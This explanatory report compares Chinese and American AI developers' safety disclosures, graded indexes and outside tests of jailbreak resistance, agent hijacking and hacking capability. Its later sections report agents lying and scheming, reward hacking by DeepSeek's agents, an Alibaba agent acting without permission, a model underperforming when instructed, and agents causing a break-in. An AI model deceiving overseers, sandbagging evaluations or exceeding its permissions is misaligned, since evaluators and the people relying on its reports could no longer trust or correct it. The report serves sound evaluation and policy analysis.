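The strict rule makes most sense for refusals and jailbreaks, since a small or specialised version of a model may have weaker safeguards than the flagship. It makes less sense for dangerous capabilities, because a smaller model in the same family is usually less capable.

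The press accounts do not give the number of families the 857 releases belong to. If the average family had five releases, and each of the 31 results came from a different family, about 18% of the 171 or so families would have a result. For the share to reach half, the average family would need about 14 releases. The rule could therefore make the percentage several times smaller, but even without it, publishing would probably not be a general habit.

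The 857 releases also include 116 research models, and counting only the 741 intended for products would raise the share to 4.2% at most. The period begins more than two years before Anthropic issued its first safety policy in September 2023, so the total includes old models that few people anywhere would have tested for catastrophic risks. Yearly counts would show whether Chinese companies have begun to publish more.

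SemiAnalysis also warned against using its percentages to rank the companies, since developers name model sizes and versions differently. A company that releases many small variants would look worse than one that releases a single large model, even if both had tested their flagships equally well.

SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. This finding does not depend on how anyone counts variants, and it concerns the models that matter most for catastrophic risk. However, a company that published thorough tests in only two of these areas would still not meet this standard.

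Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 has since covered all three areas, although an outsider ran the tests and published the results well after the model's apparent release.

### The missing American figure

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable percentage for American developers. The Indian Express says only that the leading American companies have released safety documents with some of their most important models. If someone counted every small, experimental and specialised American model since 2021, the American share might also be low. The 3.6% figure therefore does not show how far Chinese companies are behind American ones.

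The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares what nine companies had published about their leading models by 3 June 2026. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. All five American companies in the index (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published risk assessment results for both cyberattacks and biological or chemical risks. The three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) and the French company Mistral had published none in either area.

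This is good evidence that American companies publish more than the others. It is weaker evidence of a gap between China and the West, because the only European company in the index published as little as the Chinese ones.

The American documents also vary widely. Anthropic explained why it believed Claude Opus 4.7 had not crossed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. xAI reported test scores for Grok 4.1 but did not assign it a risk level. The Chinese developer Z.ai said that it had released the same version of GLM-5 that went through its final safety evaluations. That would reassure readers who already trusted the evaluations, but Z.ai gave no details that others could check.

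Anthropic and the Chinese developer Z.ai have both used CyberGym, which tests whether an AI model can find or reproduce flaws in real software. Anthropic used it to assess the hacking risk from Claude Opus 4.7, while Z.ai reported GLM-5's score of 43.2% as a measure of ability. The Future of Life Institute did not treat Z.ai's score as risk assessment, which is fair given how Z.ai presented it, although an outsider can still use the score to judge how dangerous the model might be. Some Chinese evidence about dangerous capabilities may therefore be in the performance tables of technical reports, where a search for safety results could miss it.

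### What silence can tell an outsider

SemiAnalysis said that finding no published result does not prove that nobody ran a test. A missing result is stronger evidence that no test was run if companies that do test usually publish their results.

Suppose that half of all developers test thoroughly, and that the other half do not and publish nothing. If 90% of the thorough testers publish their results, a developer that publishes nothing has a 9% chance of being a thorough tester. If 10% publish, the chance is 47%, close to the initial 50%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why publishing nothing can be stronger evidence of inadequate testing in one country than in another, if thorough testers publish at different rates.

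American conditions are closer to the first case. California now requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they deploy a new frontier model. The summaries must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The Future of Life Institute lists similar provisions in the New York and Illinois laws. A large American developer that publishes nothing about a new frontier model may therefore be breaking the law as well as departing from its rivals' practice.

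Chinese companies have fewer reasons to publish, since their test material goes to the regulator confidentially. SemiAnalysis also counted results on harmful output and refusals, which overlap with the content tests for filing. If a chatbot went through filing, the lack of a public result is therefore very weak evidence that the company didn't test its answers.

Silence about dangerous capabilities is more informative because no Chinese rule requires companies to test for them. The Asia Society delegation also found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance. A company that tests mainly for what the law requires may well not have run a thorough test for a capability such as help with biological weapons. That is a reasonable expectation about the industry as a whole, but it does not establish what any particular developer has done.

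A draft standard from Shanghai could lead companies to produce more evidence. According to the Future of Life Institute, the draft lists dangerous capabilities such as deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, but its detailed requirements focus on cyberattacks. Companies that follow it would have to write a report with quantitative results and an analysis of false positives and false negatives. The standard would only be a recommendation, and the reports need not be public, so it might improve companies' records without giving outsiders much more information.

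Other organisations also publish some results. ChinAI reports that CAICT invited companies to register their models for safety assessments in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. SemiAnalysis looked at model cards, launch notes and technical reports, so it may have missed results published this way. But registration is voluntary, so a company that expected a bad result could stay away.

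Companies sometimes publish unflattering results about their own models. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* found a statistic "buried" in DeepSeek's technical papers showing a jailbreak rate up to three times those of equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek claimed that a separate "risk control system" had solved the problem. The admission is more credible than the reassurance, because a developer has little reason to exaggerate its model's weaknesses.

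Whatever a developer's reason for not publishing a test result, a hospital or bank choosing a model can't use a result that only the developer and the regulator have seen. Late publication causes a similar problem. For 22 of the 31 releases with a result, the result appeared only after people could use the model.

### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

SemiAnalysis counted documents, while the Future of Life Institute asks experts to judge them. The fourth edition of the institute's index, dated July 2026, covers 37 indicators in six domains. Institute staff collected public evidence and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F. The panel included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zeng Yi, the Beijing researcher who has called for a halt to work on superintelligence until developers can guarantee control.

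Not every expert graded every domain, and each expert chose how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domains with equal weight.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
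| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

No company scored above D+ in "existential safety", which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. In risk assessment, the three Chinese companies received an F because they had published almost nothing for the experts to assess. But the experts found Z.ai more open than its Chinese peers. They also credited Alibaba with better benchmark results than they had expected and with disclosing its model's tendency towards misaligned behaviour.

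A company can publish more and still receive a lower overall grade. xAI ranked below Z.ai and Alibaba even though it had released results on dangerous capabilities and they had not. One reason was its F for current harms, for which experts cited reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of children on a large scale.

The previous edition received more attention for its Chinese results. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reported in December 2025 that all three Chinese companies had scored in the D range, with Alibaba Cloud last at D-. But the grades reprinted in the 2026 edition show that the main division was between three American companies and everyone else. Meta and xAI received the same D as Z.ai and DeepSeek. Meta ranked sixth of eight, behind the three leaders and xAI, so one Chinese company must have finished ahead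 of it.

By July 2026 DeepSeek had fallen from D to F and Z.ai from D to D-, while Alibaba stayed at D-. xAI also fell to F, and Mistral, new to the index, received an F. The institute had added indicators on military use and serious incidents, and one expert had joined the panel, so a lower grade does not necessarily mean that a company's practices had worsened.

The grades also go out of date quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) used evidence gathered up to 8 November 2025, and the later edition used evidence up to 3 June 2026. In August, the newsletter Inferential Gap (2026) wrote that Z.ai had, in just over a month, made two of the most significant frontier safety moves by any Chinese developer. The July grade could not reflect these moves. The index also covers only three of the nine developers in SemiAnalysis's count, leaving out Moonshot, ByteDance and Tencent,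 among others.

### The index's own caveat

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that comparing Chinese and American companies fairly is hard. American companies often make voluntary promises, while Chinese companies more often work under government standards and drafts that are not yet in force. The institute says it is not obvious which a company is more likely to follow. It adds that Chinese companies may make fewer promises partly because their regulators expect different things of them. To reduce bias, it gave the experts a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain.

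This helped the Chinese companies in some respects. According to Asia Financial, the institute said in the December 2025 edition that binding rules on labelling and incident reporting, and voluntary national standards, gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western ones on some indicators. In 2026 it said that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected their regulatory environment rather than their own leadership. A company therefore gets some credit for obeying the law, but less than for a voluntary programme that goes further.

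Some indicators still suit Western companies better. One is whether a company has reported to the G7 group of wealthy democracies under its Hiroshima AI Process. The institute notes that none of the three Chinese companies is based in a G7 country. Another is whether the company has signed the European Union's Code of Practice, and a third is whether it answered the institute's questionnaire. Z.ai answered the questionnaire, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

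An indicator on superintelligence favours Z.ai. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. None of the American companies' leaders had signed it. But Zhang's colleague Tang Jie has named superintelligence as a goal for Z.ai, so the signature is weak evidence of what the company will do.

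Several practices that Chinese companies lack are also uncommon in the West. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. Google DeepMind and Meta had published neither the standing instructions given to their chatbots nor a detailed specification of how their models should behave, and neither had the three Chinese companies.

The Future of Life Institute says it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor safety work at any of the nine companies, because each controls what it discloses.

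### Does the ranking depend on voluntary disclosure?

One way to examine the objection about Chinese norms is to remove governance and information sharing, the two domains that depend most on Western corporate habits. The table converts the published letter grades for the other four domains to the index's numerical scale, where A is 4.0, B is 3.0, C is 2.0, D is 1.0 and F is 0, with 0.3 added for a plus and subtracted for a minus. The last column averages the four numbers.

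| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade and score, July 2026 | Recalculated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | 2.25 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | 1.98 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | 1.83 |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | 0.93 |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | 0.60 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | 0.60 |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | 0.18 |
| Mistral | Not included | F (0.33) | 0.00 |

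The order does not change, except that Z.ai and Alibaba now tie. Removing safety frameworks too, since they are also a Western invention, leaves Meta ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba, 0.67 to 0.57, and ties xAI with DeepSeek. The three leaders remain far ahead in both versions.

These figures are less precise than they look, because the institute appears to round its letter grades down. Anthropic's 2.66, for example, counts as a C+ although it is much closer to the 2.7 needed for a B-. Even if each of Meta's four grades were at the top of its range, Meta would average less than 1.4, still well behind Google DeepMind. The lower six companies are close enough that rounding could change their order.

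Even after the recalculation, the grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks still reward a company for publishing, because risk assessment is graded mostly from model cards and safety frameworks from published policies. Only the current harms grade relies mainly on how models and products perform, based on safety benchmarks, protection of users and the record of serious incidents.

The order changes when companies are graded on current harms alone. Z.ai and Alibaba, with C-, move ahead of Meta and come one step behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind. DeepSeek ties with Meta at D-, and xAI and Mistral come last. This supports the argument that documentation accounts for much of the Chinese companies' low overall scores. It does not show that their models are as safe as the leaders' against catastrophic misuse, because this domain also covers watermarks and child safety, among other things.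 The experts warned that passing the benchmarks showed little more than "basic functionality".

The leading companies' documents have gaps too. The experts found that none of the nine companies had run human uplift trials on the flagship models they assessed. These trials test whether people who use a model are more able to cause harm than people who don't. Almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their tests only after its own staff had used the model widely.

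### Transparency about data

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) examines a different kind of openness in its Foundation Model Transparency Index, first published in October 2023. The index covers, among other things, what a company reveals about the data it used to build a model.

Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* includes DeepSeek's admission that some web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek denied deliberately adding such text during the final phase of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The researchers found that DeepSeek still did not make clear which data it had itself collected from the web and which came from existing public datasets.

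This kind of openness helps people study copyright, bias or how companies copy each other's models, but it reveals little about dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek can describe its data and release a model's weights without publishing a single test on biological weapons. OpenAI did the reverse with Astra, publishing its hacking results while keeping the weights private. A single transparency score can therefore hide whether a company explained how it made a model or what the model can do.

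### Reporting incidents

Companies can also publish what went wrong during or after testing. Chinese rules from 2025 require them to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and Western rules on AI incidents are similar.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | Illegal content and users' illegal activities | No fixed number of days |
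| European Code of Practice | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| California's frontier AI law | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies |

The Chinese system differs mainly in what triggers a report, not in confidentiality, since all these reports go to authorities. The Future of Life Institute points out that the reporting duty in China's Interim Measures is not directly tied to catastrophic risks. In California and New York, by contrast, a company must report if a model, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Other triggers include death or injury caused by stolen model weights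 or loss of control.

Western companies also publish more about misuse than these laws require. OpenAI issued nine reports on malicious users between February 2024 and February 2026, covering activities such as phishing and covert influence campaigns. Anthropic has published similar accounts, including one of a spying operation that used its Claude model. The Future of Life Institute lists legal duties for the three Chinese companies but no comparable publications.

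However, a record of voluntary publication is not a guarantee. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body, even though California law already required it to report critical safety incidents. The institute found no public incident reports or commitments to notify governments from xAI or Mistral. Four American companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about threats with one another. Their industry group said in February 2026 that this had worked, but did not say which companies had shared what.

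The most revealing Chinese disclosures of 2026 came in technical papers, such as DeepSeek's account of reward hacking by its own agents. The Future of Life Institute also records an Alibaba incident in which an agent acted without permission. The institute's experts thought Alibaba had dealt with it properly.

Someone counting safety results could easily miss these admissions, because a paper may describe a failure during training without reporting a test score for a released model. The admissions show that at least some Chinese companies watch for this behaviour and will write about it. But researchers choose which failures to include, and they have a professional reason to pick those that teach other researchers something or that they have already fixed. A reader cannot tell from such a paper how often agents misbehaved, or whether the company left out a worse case.

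Companies can also withdraw what they publish. Z.ai removed its list of software flaws found by GLM-5.3, which had served outsiders both as a security notice and as evidence of how well the model could hack. State vulnerability databases may still record the flaws that GLM-5.3 finds in future, but those records will not help outsiders judge how dangerous the model is unless they name it as the finder.

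## How the models behave in safety tests

Outsiders can test a company's models themselves instead of relying on what it publishes. Government institutes, universities, non-profits and security firms have tested models from Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance. Some of their results appear contradictory, often because the testers were measuring different things.

### What a safety test measures

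Most tests look at one or more of four things:

- Refusal is whether a model declines a harmful request that someone makes openly.
- Jailbreak resistance is whether the model still declines when someone tries to get past its safeguards.
- Dangerous capability is what the model could do for an attacker if it did not decline.
- Honesty under test is whether the model reports truthfully what it did and behaves as it would if nobody were checking.

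A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Concordia AI could rate DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 as less dangerous than its strongest rivals and still criticise its safeguards, because a model that cannot write a working cyberattack does little damage even if it agrees to a request for one.

For weapons and hacking, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes automated tests, expert red-teaming, and human uplift trials. The automated tests range from multiple-choice questions to long tasks that a model carries out as an agent. One of them, the VCT, has 322 questions by PhD-level virologists about practical laboratory work. A high score shows that the model has expert knowledge, but only an uplift trial can show whether a novice could use it.

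Testers often keep their questions and methods secret to avoid helping people misuse models. This secrecy also makes it harder for others to check a test's quality or compare its results with those of other tests.

### How the same model can pass and fail

The American government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on 8 July, about three weeks after Z.ai released the model's weights. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 hacking requests, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best. It refused none of another ten tasks, which involved writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) but did not state a malicious purpose.

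Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would have about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten. The result still suggests that GLM-5.2 responds mainly to the stated purpose of a request. Such requests are hard for any developer to judge, since security professionals also write exploits to prove that a flaw is real and needs fixing.

SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. This agrees with CAISI's result for the same model on exploits but seems to conflict with CAISI's result on openly malicious requests. Both testers could be right if SaferAI's tasks did not state a harmful purpose.

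#### Weights or online service

Results also depend on how testers access a model, because a downloaded copy lacks the filters around an online service. In its safeguard tests, CAISI used the American models through cloud services with their public filters on, but ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 from downloaded weights on its own servers, without adding filters. This is a realistic comparison for someone choosing between a downloaded Chinese model and an American online service, but a poor one between Z.ai's own online service and Anthropic's. CAISI warns that tests through the Chinese developers' services might give different results, especially for safeguards.

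Concordia AI and Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek's online service instead. If their refusal rates differed from CAISI's, the filters could account for some of the difference.

Capability tests have the opposite problem, because a refusal can hide what a model can do. CAISI measured the American models' hacking ability with the outer filters switched off. SaferAI evidently lacked this option for Claude Opus 4.7, which refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test. The Next Web nevertheless reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on hacking and biology tasks. The unfinished test is weak evidence for the comparison with Opus 4.7 on hacking.

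#### Language

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) is one of the broadest comparisons of Chinese and American models. A team led by Fudan University in Shanghai, with members in Australia and the United States, tested four models that work with text and images and two that generate images. They also tested the first four in 18 languages.

All four models did worse in the multilingual test than on the standard benchmarks, which were mostly in English. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL fell by 16 points, from 80.2% safe answers to 64.0%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell by 14 points, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast each fell by 21. The Chinese model's fall was therefore within the range of the American models'. Because these were separate evaluations, language may not explain the whole difference. But a model that passes a Chinese filing test in Chinese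 and English could behave quite differently in Turkish.

#### The tester's idea of harm

Testers also choose which harms to look for. EuroSafeAI, a small group in Zurich, focuses on democracy and human rights. Its *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* gave Z.ai's GLM-5 63 out of 100 overall for the first quarter of 2026. The model scored 96 for resisting political harms such as propaganda and surveillance, 82 for resisting authoritarianism and 73 for human rights, but 0 for resisting distorted accounts of historical events.

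The overall score is almost exactly the average of those four numbers, so it doesn't show the most striking result. A zero on a 100-point scale calls for caution, because either a strict scoring rule or failure on every question could produce it. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 doesn't test historical accuracy, and a Chinese content test could reward some answers that EuroSafeAI would fail.

| Model and tester | Good result | Bad result | What changed |
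|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, CAISI | Refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests | Refused none of 10 exploit-writing tasks | Whether the request stated a harmful purpose |
| Qwen3-VL, Ma and colleagues | 77.1% on compliance with regulations, second of four models | 33.4% under jailbreak attacks, last of four | Whether someone attacked the safeguards |
| GLM-5, EuroSafeAI | 96 out of 100 for resisting political harms | 0 out of 100 for resisting distorted history | The kind of harm |

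### Hacking ability

The most detailed Western tests of Chinese models concern hacking. CAISI used ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for up to 16 milestones, from crashing the program to running its own commands. CAISI also used CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult "capture the flag" problems, which require breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems.

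| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not tested | 32% (estimate) |

CAISI uses item response theory to combine results from different tests. Examiners developed this method to compare students who answer questions of unequal difficulty. Each model has an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the difference between them determines the model's chance of solving the task. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points stronger has about a 91% chance.

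CAISI used this method to produce the estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The method can compare models that have not all taken the same tests, but it treats hacking as a single ability. A model that is good at finding flaws but bad at exploiting them gets one number, which may not describe either skill well.

That distinction may explain a disagreement over GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found the model on a par with leading American models. The firms tested it on investigating security incidents and finding flaws, whereas ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw and tests what the model can do with it. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai later claimed that GLM-5.3 beat two American models at finding known flaws but trailed both on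 ExploitBench.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) broadly agrees with CAISI. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

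#### The joint test of Kimi K3

The two governments jointly assessed Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) first appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before it planned to release the weights. This gave outsiders some independent evidence before anyone could download the model.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target, on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. CAISI's earlier report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on the same benchmark, so comparing Kimi K3's score with that figure would overstate its lead.

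The institutes also tested Kimi K3 in a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Two closed models had done so in six and seven of ten attempts.

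UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. A real target would be harder, because the simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and contained a deliberately built attack route. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. A model that succeeded 30% of the time would have a 15% chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts.

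Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during these tests. The American models ran with their outer filters off, so the institutes' capability results cannot show how much better the public versions would have behaved. The tests also came before Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Moonshot says it removed hacking material from that model's training.

Hacking results go out of date quickly. Mythos Preview's 57.2% was the best ExploitBench score in CAISI's July report, and by September OpenAI was reporting 100% for Astra. Even if the two testers ran the benchmark somewhat differently, it can no longer distinguish the strongest models, though it is still useful for those that score well below them, such as Kimi K3.

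### Biology, jailbreaks and hijacked agents

In biology, CAISI tested safeguards rather than the ability to build a weapon. It asked the models sensitive questions and measured how often they fully complied and how much relevant detail they gave. GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed answer full of mistakes would count against a model as heavily as an accurate one.

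Jailbreaks often reduced the detail in GLM-5.2's answers on both hacking and biology, so they did not always make the model more dangerous. A tester who recorded only whether the model complied could count an attack as successful even if the attacker gained nothing useful. Measuring detail is therefore an improvement, and it led CAISI to call GLM-5.2 moderately robust to public jailbreaks.

CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for a user. In a simulated office with emails, calendars and documents, none of the 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software that kept searching for new attacks. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. CAISI describes this advantage cautiously because the second test covered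 only one malicious task and one place to hide the instructions.

Ma and colleagues found weaknesses under attack in every model they tested. Their text results give the percentage of safe answers in four evaluations.

| Model | Standard benchmarks | Jailbreak attacks | 18 languages | Compliance with regulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 54.3% | 77.5% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 41.2% | 67.0% | 73.5% |
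| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 33.4% | 64.0% | 77.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 46.4% | 46.0% | 46.0% |

Qwen3-VL scored lowest under attack, about 47 points below its benchmark score, but Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by the same amount. In the worst case, safety rates fell below 6%. Ma and colleagues describe Qwen3-VL as a rule-follower that handles explicit rules well and disguised harmful requests badly. Those rules included the European Union's AI Act and guidance from NIST, so training for Chinese regulation alone does not explain the model's good compliance score.

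When requests combined text and pictures, Qwen3-VL came second to GPT-5.2 both on standard benchmarks, with 83.3%, and under attack, with 78.9%. A company could therefore call Qwen3-VL either the least robust or the second most robust of the four models, depending on whether it quoted the results for text alone or for text with pictures. Among the image generators, ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 did worse than Google's Nano Banana Pro in every evaluation. The difference was largest under attack, where Seedream gave safe results 19.7% of the time and Nano Banana Pro 54.0%.

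The study's use of models from Alibaba's Qwen family may have biased its results for Qwen3-VL. One Qwen model classified most of the benchmark answers as safe or unsafe, and may have been more lenient towards Qwen3-VL because of its similar style. Another had removed the easy questions from three of the five benchmarks, leaving questions that a Qwen model found difficult, which could have hurt Qwen3-VL's results. These biases work in opposite directions, and the scores don't show which was larger.

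The summary of Grok's results is also unreliable. Ma and colleagues rank Grok last or nearly last on every measure, but it comes second under attack in their own figures. Its scores for languages and compliance are identical to two decimal places, which might be a coincidence or a copying error.

### What Chinese evaluators have found

Concordia AI runs the most regular Chinese comparison of model safety. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* introduced its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform with a report on the third quarter of 2025. The platform covers 15 developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and looks at hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia AI created it because companies' assessments of their own models lacked common standards and independent checks, and one-off outside tests could not track changes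 over time.

Concordia AI's report on the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control was stagnating. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference on 19 July. In August, it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

Risk can rise even as safeguards improve if models' capabilities grow faster. However, the August increase is hard to interpret because the platform's version changed. Unless Concordia AI rescored the older models with the same tests, the new version could account for some of the increase. The trend in loss-of-control safety deserves more attention because it suggests that training a model to refuse dangerous questions does not by itself make its agents more controllable.

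Shanghai AI Laboratory sorts models into risk zones. In its first risk analysis, in July 2025, the lab put most of the 18 models it tested in the yellow zone for persuasion because they influenced people effectively. It could not rule out that most also belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and said it would need a more detailed study of how someone might cause harm. The 18 included both Chinese and foreign models, and these findings applied to most of them, so the zones did not cleanly separate Chinese models from foreign ones.

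*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) updated the laboratory's analysis in February 2026. It covers five areas, including hacking and persuasion, in more detail than before because AI agents have spread rapidly. The laboratory also builds models, so it has an interest in how its field looks, as American companies do when they assess themselves.

CAICT assessed 15 Chinese models in 2025 and rated two of them high-risk. This result is useful mainly as evidence that Chinese models differ from one another, since a single risk label does not show which kind of danger a model poses. Fangcun AI also found safety gaps in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

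Chinese evaluators seem willing to criticise Chinese models. Concordia AI found fault with DeepSeek's safeguards in an assessment that DeepSeek paid for, and the Fudan team ranked Qwen3-VL last in tests using text attacks. Findings from both countries suggest that weak resistance to attacks is a common problem, although CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest that some newer Chinese models have improved.

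The two sides differ most clearly in what they choose to study. Shanghai AI Laboratory treats persuasion as a frontier risk, while CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 does not cover it. CAISI plots Chinese and American models on separate trend lines because one purpose of its work is to compare the two countries. CAISI could report a model as a security concern for the United States, while Shanghai AI Laboratory could report the same model as one of many worldwide in the yellow zone.

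### Agents that deceive or evade limits

Kimi K3 attempted attacks because the testers told it to. In deception, by contrast, an agent pursues a goal by means that its user or developer has forbidden, or hides what it has done. A high refusal rate offers little protection against deception, because nobody has made a harmful request for the agent to refuse.

Reuters concluded in a 2026 investigation that Chinese agents can lie and scheme much as American ones do. The incidents at DeepSeek and Alibaba support this, but they do not show how often the behaviour occurs, because the companies did not report how many ordinary runs ended without trouble.

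It is also hard to measure because a model may detect that it is being tested. If a Chinese model could underperform without being caught, as Astra could when instructed to, any of the evaluations described above might make it look safer or less capable than it is. Outsiders with only the public interface see the model's answers and perhaps its written reasoning, while the developer can compare its behaviour across thousands of training runs.

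The testers' evidence does not support a large difference between Chinese and American agents here. American agents caused the break-in at Hugging Face, and developers in both countries have recorded agents cheating during training. However, no published study has run the same deception tests, with the same access, on a large group of Chinese and American agents, so their rates of deception could still differ considerably.

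### Differences within and between countries

Whether Chinese models differ more from each other than from American models depends on what the tester measures. On the standard text benchmarks in Ma and colleagues' study, the American models' scores were 25 points apart, and Qwen3-VL scored between them. A buyer who chose Grok over Qwen because Grok was American would have got fewer safe answers. The study tested only one Chinese model, so it cannot show how much Chinese models vary. The web edition, Ma, Wang and colleagues' *A Safety Report*, adds ByteDance's Doubao 1.8, bringing the total to only two Chinese models.

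The gap between Chinese and American models was clearer for exploits. Kimi K3 led GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, by 8 points in the joint test. In CAISI's own results, GLM-5.2 was 17 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 and 36 behind Mythos Preview. This gap favours the Chinese models on safety, because they were less able to help an attacker.

On sensitive biology questions, every Chinese model that CAISI tested complied more often than every American one, though the Chinese models also varied among themselves. This is weaker evidence of a national difference than it seems, because all the Chinese models ran from open weights with no outer filters, while all the American models were closed services with filters.

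Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) helps separate the two explanations because it includes an American open-weight model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. It compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Nemotron and two Chinese open models. Opus did better than all three, and its advantage was greatest when software searched for attacks automatically. One reason is that the models' thinking traces, the reasoning they write before an answer, can reveal harmful material even if the final answer does not.

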